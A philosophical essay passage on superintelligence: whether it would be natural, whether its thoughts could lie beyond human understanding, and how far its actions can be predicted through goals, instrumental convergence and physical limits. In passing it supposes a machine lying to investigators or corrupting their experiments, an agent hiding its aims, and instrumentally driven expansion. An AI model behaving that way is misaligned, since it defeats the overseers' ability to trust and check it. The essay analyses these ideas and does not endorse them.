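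Carrier also describes a god that would be natural. "Theostoa", which he bases on Stoic theology, has a body of very fine material that fills the universe. It senses everything because it touches everything, and the material is also its brain. If each of its thoughts consists of mindless particles interacting, Theostoa is not supernatural. Its existence is compatible with naturalism only if its origin is also natural, for example if it evolved without guidance or natural beings built it. Carrier can vaguely imagine humans building something like it in the distant future.

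By this standard, a superintelligence that ran on computer chips would be natural however clever it was, because its thinking would depend on transistors, which are mindless however many there are. It would be supernatural only if some of its thinking did not depend on mindless parts at all, and people could look for evidence of this without understanding what it thought. They could switch off some of the chips and see whether its performance suffered. Fishman similarly argues that damage to particular parts of the human brain impairs particular mental abilities, as we would expect if the mind depends on the brain but not if it is an immaterial soul. If a machine kept answering questions after engineers had removed every chip and ruled out a hidden copy, Carrier's definition would give them some reason to take the supernatural seriously.

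A drawback of Carrier's definition, raised in *Naturalism Defined* (2010), a post on a philosophy blog, is that it excludes the naturalistic dualism of David Chalmers. Chalmers thinks that conscious experience does not reduce to anything physical but is connected to the physical world by natural laws. If he is right, any conscious superintelligence would be supernatural on Carrier's definition, but so would any conscious animal, so superiority to us would not be the reason.

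### Could anything count against naturalism?

If a thing can be natural and permanently beyond us, naturalism may seem impossible to falsify. Steven Novella, in *Science and Supernaturalism* (2007), accepts that it is. A reader had suggested that one miracle would refute it, such as the biologist Richard Dawkins levitating on stage among angels and flying pigs. Novella replied that advanced aliens might be responsible, and that we could say only that we had no explanation yet. A truly supernatural event would be an anomaly that research could never explain, but however long we waited, we could not establish this.

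Many naturalists say that science supports their view of the world, and also that science may consider only natural explanations. Dilley argues in *Scientific Naturalism* that if they accept both claims, science could never disconfirm their view, and they are moving towards a kind of fundamentalism.

Dilley's criticism seems right about the intrinsic version of methodological naturalism, since a search that allows only one kind of answer can't provide much support for that kind of answer. It does not work against the provisory version, which lets scientists accept a supernatural explanation. The argument from access also allows that something could count against naturalism. It implies only that our being unable to investigate a thing is not enough to do so.

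Novella is right that no observation could refute naturalism conclusively, but the same is true of most theories. Carrier compares people who would always expect a hidden natural mechanism with people who accept all the evidence for aerodynamics and still suspect that undetected sky faeries keep aeroplanes up. He thinks that if wizards' spells worked reliably and a long investigation found no machinery behind them, scientists should provisionally accept that the spells were magic.

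An anomaly could be evidence of a supernatural origin without remaining unexplained for ever. Suppose scientists explain a fifth of the remaining natural anomalies every decade and would never explain a supernatural one. A natural anomaly would then have about an 11 per cent chance of remaining unexplained after a century of research, and about a 0.1 per cent chance after three. An anomaly still unexplained after three centuries would therefore favour a supernatural origin by a likelihood ratio of about 800. Starting odds of a million to one in favour of a natural origin would fall to about 1,200 to one.

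But suppose that 1 per cent of natural anomalies are permanently beyond human understanding. A natural anomaly would then always have at least a 1 per cent chance of remaining unexplained, so the ratio could never exceed 100, even after a million years. The objection therefore seems partly correct, because the more natural things we believe to be beyond us, the less our failure to explain something can count against naturalism.

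Other kinds of evidence would not have this weakness. Boudry and colleagues imagine that every dating method put the age of the Earth at 6,000 years, and that species appeared in the fossil record without any sign of ancestors. A particular supernatural hypothesis would lead us to expect these findings, so they would be more than a failure to explain something. Novella's own reason for accepting naturalism is also empirical. He observes that today's anomalies differ from those of a century ago, and that no well-established phenomenon has defied all explanation for centuries.

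### Is "natural but unknowable" an empty promise?

The builders of a machine would know what it consisted of, even if they could not follow what it did, so they would have grounds for calling it natural. We would have no such knowledge of a voice from the sky that answered every question correctly. If we called the voice natural, a critic could fairly complain that we were promising an explanation that would never arrive. We would be relying on the past success of naturalism, which is real evidence, but not evidence about the voice in particular.

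The word "natural" also has some content when no explanation is available. Carrier writes in a later restatement that we may not always be able to tell whether a thing is natural, but we can understand how the world would differ if it were. If a mind is natural in his sense, it will stop thinking when enough of its parts stop working. If it also obeys the known laws of physics, it can't send a message faster than light. We can make both predictions without understanding the mind's thoughts. Calling the mind supernatural would not explain it any better. Mahner argues that explaining something mysterious by a supernatural cause is explaining the unknown by something even more unknown, and that "God caused it" is no more informative than "Tok caused it" unless further content is added.

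Perhaps it does not matter much whether we call something natural or supernatural. Fishman thinks that we should accept or reject claims on the evidence, whichever label they carry, and Winthrop concludes that "supernatural" is too poorly defined to be useful in philosophy. This seems mostly right for superintelligence. An engineer deciding whether to trust a machine's advice learns nothing from hearing that the machine is natural, because a natural agent could lie to its investigators or corrupt their experiments just as a demon could. The label "supernatural" matters mainly because some people infer from it that there is no point in investigating, but that would not follow even if the label were correct. As Boudry and colleagues observe, a real supernatural phenomenon would probably attract a great many scientists.

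The argument from access does not show that people could understand a superior mind. A thing can be natural and still out of reach, as distant galaxies are. If the human brain is an evolved organ, it would be unsurprising for some natural things to be beyond its understanding, and the thoughts of a much better mind are a plausible example.

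## Whether some thoughts are beyond any human

Some philosophers think that the human mind has built-in limits, as other animals' minds do. If they are right, people might never be able to follow some of a superior mind's reasoning, however patiently it explained itself. Other writers think that anyone who can reason abstractly can follow any reasoning, given enough time and paper. Both sides accept that a much faster mind would be hard to keep up with.

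### Problems, mysteries and monkeys

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. He suggests that a species with a different cognitive structure might find some of our mysteries trivial, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive closure (philosophy)*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly expected there to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (quoted in The Next Web, 2019).

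In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. His examples are that a monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and that we can grasp things that a monkey cannot, such as what it is to be an electron. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who disputes this comparison with animals, describes a version of it in *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?* (2017): just as dogs will never understand prime numbers or polyphonic music, there must be things that we will never understand.

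McGinn also imagined a mind that could form ideas only by copying what it had perceived, as the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought ours do. This mind could never form the idea of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It would still see iron rust and water freeze, and it might feel sure that both had an explanation, but it would never find one. McGinn thinks that we are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must produce it, but that we cannot form a concept of that property. Through introspection, for example, we observe our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He grants that philosophers' long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

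Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that McGinn's notion of cognitive closure is demanding. The obstacle must lie in the mind, so a lack of time or money does not count, and neither does the edge of the visible universe, which no observer could see past. The closure must also be complete, so that this kind of mind could never arrive at a true theory of the thing. Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn's evidence concerns something much weaker, the feeling that no answer would make sense. Many people have this feeling about quantum superposition, in which a particle seems to be in two places at once. But physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately what particles do, so they have the theory even if they lack an intuitive grasp of it.

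This seems right as a criticism of McGinn, but Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that it does not show that no thoughts are beyond human minds. A monkey has no theory of electrons at all, which is a different problem from having a theory that feels strange.

We could reasonably say that people understand a piece of reasoning, even a superior mind's, if they can apply it to new cases, work out what would follow if a premise were different, and find and fix mistakes in it. Physicists can do all this with quantum mechanics, whether or not it ever feels natural to them.

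### A machine that can imitate any other

The case against limits on human thought relies on a discovery in the theory of computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless paper tape and a finite list of rules. At each step the machine reads one square of the tape, and its rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves, and which rule it uses next. Turing proved that one such machine, called a universal machine, can imitate all the others. Given a description of another machine on its tape, it looks up that machine's rules and carries them out. An ordinary computer is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory, and so is a person with a pencil, enough paper, and the patience to follow rules.

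Some simpler devices are not universal. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. To check that every opening bracket in a line has a matching closing one, it must track how many brackets are still open, so an automaton with ten states will lose count if the brackets nest deeply enough. A pushdown automaton also has a stack of notes, of which it can read only the top one. It can match brackets to any depth, but it cannot check whether a run of a's is followed by equally long runs of b's and c's.

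Yampolskiy compares people with these weaker devices. Simple automata cannot recognise patterns that more complex ones can, and he expects that people will likewise fail to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. He concedes that people and superintelligent machines would belong to the same class if people had infinite time, but claims that in practice they would belong to different ones. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine that could hold a trillion would seem to us to have no limit. The comparison with automata therefore illustrates how large the gap might be, but does not prove that there is a barrier.

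The computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same classes of machine. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he doubts that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs. Turing machines can do far more than finite automata, but past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed. (Mathematicians have described imaginary machines that could do more, but if Fox is right about the laws of physics, nobody could build one.) Aaronson agrees that a human who thought 10,000 times faster than we do would be impressive. We could still understand a history made by such minds by playing it in extreme slow motion, although one day of their thinking would take us about 27 years to follow.

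The science-fiction writer Greg Egan made a similar claim in Egan and Blackford's *Aurealis interview* (2009). If he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, he said, his 1988 Amiga computer could do anything his 2008 iMac could except respond to events in real time. He suspects that something broadly similar is true of minds, and that any two beings capable of abstract reasoning have the same general-purpose tools. With "enough patience, and a very large notebook", people could understand whatever billion-year-old aliens had to tell them. He adds that advanced ideas are often less complicated than they look, and that many card games, for example, have more complex rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics of general relativity.

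The physicist David Deutsch goes further, holding that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that anyone can explain. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If our brains fall short only in speed or memory, he argues, we can make up the difference with computers, as we have done for centuries with pencil and paper. If they fall short in some way that no computer could remedy, then the world is not explicable, and believing that, he says, amounts to appealing to the supernatural.

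The second half of the dilemma seems mistaken. If superhumans can explain something, it has an explanation, and it would not be supernatural just because we couldn't follow the explanation. Deutsch's reply to Rees therefore depends on the first half, which assumes that computers would make up for our lack of speed and memory and that we would still understand the result.

### Thirty-two million years of arithmetic

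A single high-end AI chip can do roughly 10^15 simple arithmetic operations in a second. A person who did one operation a second and never slept would need about 32 million years to do the same work. Recording the results in a notebook, with 50 on each page, would fill 20 trillion pages, and the stack would reach more than twice as far as the Moon.

If a superintelligence ran on 10,000 such chips and thought for an hour, one person would need about 80,000 times the present age of the universe to repeat the calculation. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work and coordinated perfectly, they could reproduce one second of one chip's work in about 35 hours, but the full hour on 10,000 chips would still take them around 140,000 years.

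People could do these calculations "in principle", but we can infer almost nothing from this about what anyone will ever do. Deutsch would replace the notebook with a computer, which could repeat the chip's work in a second. But the person would then see only the output and whatever intermediate results they chose to inspect, and inspecting all of those results at one a second would again take 32 million years.

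### Following the steps without following the thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objects to Egan that even with unlimited time, a person could carry out every step of a computation without understanding it. He argues that some people could learn to carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine but could not learn linear algebra. Each step is easy, since it involves only looking at a symbol, finding a rule and writing another symbol. Yudkowsky thinks we could train even a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain this way, given infinite time and paper. The chimpanzee would still not understand what the human was thinking, and a person who simulated a superintelligence by hand might not understand its thoughts either.

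This is closely related to the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the book prescribes, and passes them back. The people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man does not understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. A common reply is that the man, the rulebook and the notes form a system that might understand Chinese even though the man does not.

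Yudkowsky does not need to settle this dispute, because Searle and these critics agree that the man himself does not understand Chinese. The critics' view even fits the objection. If someone simulated a superintelligence on paper, any real understanding would belong to the superintelligence, and the person with the pencil would only be one of its parts.

A commenter on the collection of Deutsch's remarks says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, on which computers run, and so could in principle have performed any computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it. If he had forgotten a rule, he could not have worked it out again, and he might not have noticed that it was missing. He would have failed the standard of understanding that physicists meet with quantum mechanics.

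Deutsch could accept all this, because his view doesn't require that carrying out a program's steps by hand amounts to understanding. In Harris (2016), *Surviving the Cosmos*, a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, he argues that a brain can process information in any way that a computer can, including creating knowledge, given the right program and enough time and memory. Harris asked why a superintelligent alien might not find us as hard to teach as we would find a chicken. Deutsch answered that the chicken has too little memory and doesn't know how to learn a language. He guessed that a chimpanzee's brain is probably big enough to hold that knowledge, but that we could only put it there by some kind of nanosurgery. In his view, if an alien's ideas needed more memory than we have, we could enlarge our own brains.

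This guess about chimpanzees makes Deutsch's conclusion harder to believe. If he is right, a chimpanzee has adequate hardware for quantum theory but cannot learn it, because no lesson will give it what it lacks. Similarly, our brains might be able to hold a superintelligence's ideas but have no way to learn them. Deutsch can reply that humans, unlike chimpanzees, already know how to acquire new knowledge. That may well be an important difference, but it is a claim about how people learn, and Turing's theorem does not prove it. Enlarging our brains would also change the question, since a person with a much bigger brain might understand things that no present human could.

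Harris pressed the point by imagining a plague that killed everyone with an IQ above 100 in 1850 and left only descendants with IQs of 100. He thought those descendants would probably never have come up with the idea of computation, let alone discovered that it is universal. Deutsch rejected the premise, because he thinks IQ is a matter of knowledge and culture. For most of history, he said, people had the capacity for science but made almost no progress because their cultures prevented it. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that if 24 per cent of the population could not complete a task that involved reading a driver's licence, the problem was definitely their software and not their hardware.

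Culture surely explains a lot of this, but "definitely" seems too strong. Deutsch's position is also hard to test, because whenever people fail to learn something, he can say they lacked the right prior knowledge, much as a defender of Clarke's law can say a device was not sufficiently advanced.

### Shortening the thought

People rarely understand a calculation by repeating all its steps. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion at one a second would take about 32 years. But the first and last numbers add up to 1,000,000,001, as do the second and second-last, and there are 500 million such pairs. A teenager who sees this can find the total in a minute and will know why it is right, while someone who added every number might not know why. If a superintelligence's thoughts have short versions like this, the length of its calculations need not stop us from following them.

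Yampolskiy argues that some explanations of a machine's decisions will not have short versions. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Any given lossless method can shorten fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length by ten digits or more. If we record each of a machine's decisions, with the data and model behind it, as a string of binary digits, some decisions may have no accurate explanation shorter than the full record.

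The mathematics is correct, but it has little bearing on the decisions of an intelligent agent. Strings that cannot be shortened have no pattern, like most long sequences of coin tosses, whereas an agent that reliably achieves its goals must exploit patterns in the world. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* argues that any agent with finite memory, computing power and energy must discard most of the detail it observes, just as physicists predict the expansion of a gas without tracking every particle. A superintelligence would be finite, so it would have to simplify too. Its simplifications might still be far too complicated for us, because a mind that could consider a trillion items at once would have little reason to limit itself to the seven or so that a person can hold in mind.

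Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's proof that some mathematical truths are unprovable. If an explanation of a decision is like a proof, some decisions have no explanation. But a superintelligence could not prove what is unprovable either, at least within the same system of axioms, so this argument gives no reason to think it would have explanations we could not follow.

The limit of seven items restricts people less than it seems to, because they can group items together. Most of us would struggle to remember thirty random letters but can easily remember six familiar five-letter words. A concept is a similar grouping. Someone who has the concept of energy can predict how fast a roller coaster will be going at the bottom of a hill without thinking about every bend in the track. Teachers can pass such concepts on, so students now learn in months the calculus that took Newton and Leibniz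 years to develop. Yampolskiy himself accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it. Chess and Go players already learn ideas from programs much stronger than they are.

People can also combine groupings with writing, instruments and computers. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science?* that such aids to thought can be combined in endless ways. Anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should therefore have to show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it.

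It seems unreasonable to demand an example of a thought that no human can think. Yudkowsky admits that he cannot give one, but we would be unable to give one whether or not such thoughts existed, so our failure is not evidence for either side. We have also understood many things that our brains did not evolve to understand, including, as The Next Web points out, our own origins. These successes are somewhat better evidence, but they include only thoughts that we turned out to be able to think, so we can't infer from them how many thoughts are beyond us.

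A willing superintelligent teacher would allow a better test. Suppose it spent ten years trying to teach an idea to a thousand able students. If the idea were within human reach, there might be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them would learn to use it on new cases. If it were beyond us, none would, so a single success would show that it was within reach. If they all failed, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.05, or 20, in favour of the idea being out of reach. We would also need reason to believe that the teacher was really trying and that the idea was not nonsense.

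### Ants and infectious disease

A thought experiment by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer separates two reasons why people might fail to follow a superior mind. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants according to the ants' own concepts, and writes a series of short memoirs by these humans. In one, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants before they die. The ants would be better off without these humans, but they cannot even understand the concept of an anteater farm.

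In another memoir, the humans may give the ants information but may not intervene. They eventually tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus strikes.

An ant that lived for a million years would presumably never come up with the idea of a fungal spore, because it lacks the concepts and has no way of acquiring them. Conitzer contrasts this with our position if a superintelligence were "not much further" along than we are. It might understand every subject at a level that a very talented person could just about reach in one subject, after a lifetime of study and perhaps with an AI's help. Or reaching that level might take several generations of people working together. In either case we would lack only time, and with enough effort and help we could still contribute usefully to decisions.

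Conitzer doubts that our situation would be like this, partly because humans appeared so recently that we are unlikely to be near the peak of possible intelligence. That is a reasonable point. He also observes that people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century of work on it. This seems weaker because, as Vlerick and Boudry point out, physicists can use the theory very successfully without that intuition.

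A lack of time can also keep people from acquiring a concept. If an idea took 300 years of study to grasp, nobody would ever grasp it unless an earlier generation found a shorter route for the next one. Dividing the work between people sometimes helps. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians, and few if any of them can have known every part of it in detail. They could divide the proof up because each part made sense by itself. If a thought made sense only to someone who held all its parts in mind at once, a group could not understand it by dividing it up.

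### Does the comparison with animals extend upwards?

Egan and Aaronson have a good reason to doubt comparisons in which a superintelligence is to us as we are to dogs and ants. Dogs and ants have no language in which we could explain a fungus or a prime number, but a superintelligence could use our language to give us definitions, examples and diagrams, and to answer our questions. The difference between an animal that can use abstract symbols and one that can't may be deeper than any difference between two symbol users.

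If abstract reasoning is what makes farming, writing and science possible, then the first species to reach the level of intelligence at which everything becomes comprehensible would also be the first to wonder about that level. We should therefore not find it a suspicious coincidence that our species has reached it. We should also expect to be only just above it, with perhaps little more memory and attention than a civilisation requires, so other minds could far exceed ours.

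Culture also explains part of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. In a dialogue with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that a sharp cultural shift partly caused humanity's rapid rise. A human raised without culture would not understand quantum theory either. To the extent that culture explains the gap, teaching might help us close a gap between us and a more advanced intellect. But culture can't explain the whole gap, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn algebra.

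Differences between people may be better evidence of limits than differences between species. People with very similar brains who share a language and sit in the same classes still vary greatly in how much mathematics they master. If small differences between brains can put linear algebra out of some people's reach in practice, a much larger difference could put many ideas out of everyone's reach. Deutsch would blame the teaching or the students' earlier experiences, which is hard to disprove in any particular case.

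Yampolskiy suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond us because nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ scores rank people against each other and do not measure how difficult concepts are. On the usual scale, only about one person in 10^23 would score above 250, so we could not test what such a person would understand.

It seems likely that a superintelligence would have some thoughts that no human could fully understand, at least in a lifetime and without a different brain. Universal computation does not rule this out. However, none of these arguments shows that we could not grasp such thoughts even in outline. A patient who knows no biochemistry can understand that a drug works by blocking something a tumour needs to grow, and can ask sensible questions about the risks. We cannot explain even that much to an ant, but a superintelligence could probably explain its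 thoughts to us in such outline if it wanted to.

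## Predicting what a smarter agent will do

We might be able to predict what a superior mind would do even if we could not follow its reasoning. A parent who can't follow a clever teenager's maths homework may still predict that the answers will be right. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was more pessimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He called this event a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine what would happen afterwards felt "an opaque wall across the future".

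Vinge had run into this problem himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell sent him a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge defended a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. The economist Robin Hanson was mostly satisfied, and concluded in *Singularity* (1998) that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". When someone else claimed that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy, Hanson answered that there is a "vast region of predictability"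 between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

### Why we cannot predict every move

The main argument for unpredictability is about games. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In general form, it goes as follows:

1. If you could predict a better player's move in every position, you could make the same moves yourself.
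2. If you made the same moves, you would play as well as the better player.
3. You do not play as well as the better player.
4. So you cannot predict the better player's move in every position.

Step (3) is true by assumption, and step (2) is true in chess because only the moves count. Step (1) needs some qualifications. A prediction is useless to a player if it arrives too late. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person running its program on paper, which a commenter on Arbital suggests doing, would predict each move centuries too late.

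A person could also predict Deep Blue's moves by running a copy of it, which is why Arbital limits the principle to people without a machine's help. The person and the copy together would play as well as Deep Blue, so this case is not really a counterexample.

Outside games, step (1) can fail for a different reason. We can predict that an Olympic sprinter will run 100 metres in under 11 seconds, but we can't run that fast ourselves. Similarly, if we could predict a superintelligence's decisions, we could copy them, but we would still need the factories and money to carry them out.

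Arbital also restricts the principle to games too complicated for perfect play. A careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. The adult could predict that the superintelligence would block every threat and that the game would be a draw.

Conclusion (4) rules out predicting every move, but not predicting most of them. Suppose you could predict each of a better player's moves with 95 per cent accuracy. You would have only about a 13 per cent chance of predicting all of their moves in a 40-move game, and a move you missed might be the one that beat you. Predicting every move might even require you to be the better player. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, points out that you would also have to predict your opponent's mistakes, which is a problem of psychology rather than chess.

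### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

We can sometimes predict the results of an agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves, so unpredictable actions alone do not imply Vinge's opaque wall. Yudkowsky, who says he plays about two games of chess a year, could not predict most of Kasparov's moves, but he could predict that Kasparov would beat him. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for how we become less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome as the agent gets smarter.

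Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to show that this differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose he writes down, for every chess position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each possible move, and a computer then chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, he would make exactly the same prediction about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's. Yet he could easily beat the computer and would lose badly to Kasparov.

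Suppose that at ten points in a chess game your opponent has four plausible moves, only one of which is good. You can't tell which, so you give each move a probability of 25 per cent. Kasparov finds the good move all ten times, while a player who chooses at random has about a one in a million chance of doing so. You are equally unsure of each player's next move, but you know that Kasparov chooses moves because they are good.

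For the same reason, if Kasparov makes a move that you thought very unlikely, he has probably seen something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. The same move by the random player is probably a blunder.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, posted the following day, Yudkowsky asks what he means by believing that Kasparov is better than another grandmaster, given that he would predict the same moves for both. He answers that he expects Kasparov to win when they play each other.

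Chess ratings quantify such expectations. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 800 points gives about 0.99. With an 800-point gap, a weaker player who never won would draw about one game in 50. The best chess programs have ratings roughly 800 points above those of the best humans, although the two scales are not strictly comparable because the programs mostly play each other.

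The formula doesn't require predicting anyone's moves. But the ratings come from the results of earlier games, so we couldn't use the formula for an agent that had never played. We also couldn't tell from a high chess rating how well an agent could run a hospital.

Some commenters on the post doubted that this was special to intelligence. One pointed out that if he sets his thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This seems right, and it makes Vingean uncertainty less mysterious. The thermostat produces a fixed result by adjusting its actions to the circumstances, so we can predict the result without predicting the circumstances.

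Another commenter objected that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, although nobody can predict its path. A third gave a good answer. If we knew the probability of every bounce, we could work out that the ball would reach the hole. But the probabilities we would give to Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out who will win, since they are the same for the random player. We also need to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

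### Goals and beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it probably believes and wants, and predict that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from its makeup and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that it will work as its designers intended. We take the design stance when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at the time we set. Dennett thought that the intentional stance was usually the only practical way to predict a good chess computer, because working through its circuits or program would take far too long.

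In one of Dennett's examples, a man telephones his wife to say that he is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. A Martian who could calculate the movements of every particle, but did not know that people have beliefs and desires, would find this prediction almost miraculous.

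We can take the intentional stance towards a smarter agent too, but we can predict less with it. When we predict what an ordinary person will do, we work out what we would do with the same goals and beliefs. We can't do this for Kasparov at chess because we can't find the best move, so we can predict that he will achieve his goal of winning, but not which moves he will make.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To do so, he has to assume that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. If the friend thought the flight left from the city's other airport, good route planning would take them to the wrong place. The goal must also be achievable. Even the best driver can't reach the airport if a flood has closed every road to it,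 and a chess program with only its king left can't checkmate its opponent.

### When we do not know what an agent wants

Assumptions about goals matter even more. Suppose a mother's chess rating is 800 points higher than her daughter's. If the mother is trying to win, her expected score is 0.99. If she wants her daughter to win, it might be 0.01, since she is also very good at losing on purpose. If we think these aims are equally likely, her expected score is 0.5, the same as if the players were equally strong. Learning that her lead was really 2,000 points would make us surer that she would get the result she wanted, but it wouldn't help us predict who would win, because we still wouldn't know which result she wanted.

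The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar point about the argument that living things must have had an intelligent designer. Its defenders say that an organ as complex as the eye would be very improbable if living things arose by chance but quite probable if someone designed them. Sober objected that we can't assign the second probability until we say what the designer would want and be able to do. For example, a designer who wanted all animals to be blind would be very unlikely to give them eyes.

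When we find a watch on a heath, we can infer a watchmaker because we already know humans like to tell the time and can make watches. We have no such background knowledge about the designer of eyes. Sober's objection also applies to some arguments against design. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a sensible God would not have given the panda a clumsy thumb, but this too assumes we know what God would want.

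We need an independent reason to think that the designer wanted exactly the eyes we see. Simply assuming this aim would make the evidence certain given the design hypothesis, but someone could do the same for any other hypothesis by adding whatever details the evidence required.

As an explanation, "a superintelligence did it" has the same problem as "a designer did it". If every car in a city stopped at noon, we could not say how likely a superintelligence would be to do this, because we would not know whether it had any interest in stopping cars. We also could not use the hypothesis to predict whether the cars would start again at one o'clock.

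We might know more about the aims of a machine that people built. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Bostrom's suggestion that we could predict a world run by superintelligences by working out what their creators would value. In his view, the superintelligences would arrange matter to contain as much of the valued thing as possible. This would work only if the creators succeeded in giving a machine their own values, and if we knew which creators would build one first.

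We could also infer an agent's aims from the results of its past actions. If a player has won 100 games against a variety of opponents, the simplest explanation is probably that it wants to win, and we can test this on the 101st game. This avoids Sober's objection, because we infer the aim from one set of results and use it to predict another. However, we would also expect 100 wins from a player who wants prize money, and who might lose the next game if somebody offered a larger sum to do so. It is even harder to infer the aims of an agent that deliberately hides them.

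### Things that almost any agent would want

We may be able to predict some of what an agent will do without knowing its final goal, because some subgoals are useful for almost any goal. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables were an efficient way to move electrical energy, and that the machine's makers were intelligent, even if we didn't know what they used the energy for.

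This partly answers Sober, because we can average over the aims that an agent might have. Suppose a superintelligence takes control of an island, and we think it wants either to protect the wildlife or to prove as many theorems as possible. The probability that it builds large power stations might be 0.8 if it wants to protect the wildlife and 0.99 if it wants to prove theorems. The overall probability is then between 0.8 and 0.99, however likely we think each aim is. But the people on the island probably care more about whether it leaves the forest standing. If the probability of that is 0.95 on the first aim and 0.05 on the second, the overall probability could be almost anything between those figures, depending on how likely we think each aim is.

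Yampolskiy seems to go too far in claiming that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same subgoals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. An agent that wanted only to keep one room at 20°C for an hour would have little reason to spend that hour improving its mind. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, but this too is plausible only if more matter and energy would help it achieve its goals.

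### Limits that apply to every agent

We can also make predictions by working out what no agent could do, whatever it wanted. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to claim that we can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, since we can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Vinge had suggested that superhumans might attain any goal that humans could state and objectively measure. After reading Nielsen's comments, he agreed that some clear goals would be unattainable.

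Chemical reactions, for example, rearrange atoms without changing their nuclei, so however clever an agent is, it can't turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary chemicals. It could do this in a particle accelerator, as physicists already have, so we have to be careful to exclude only what the law rules out.

Computing power is also limited. Chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions. A computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need more than a billion times the present age of the universe to finish. We can therefore predict that no such computer will ever play perfect chess by that method. But we can't infer from this how well it could play by other methods, and Kasparov played superbly while examining a tiny number of positions. Some other supposed limits on computation rest on unproved conjectures, so they could turn out to be wrong.

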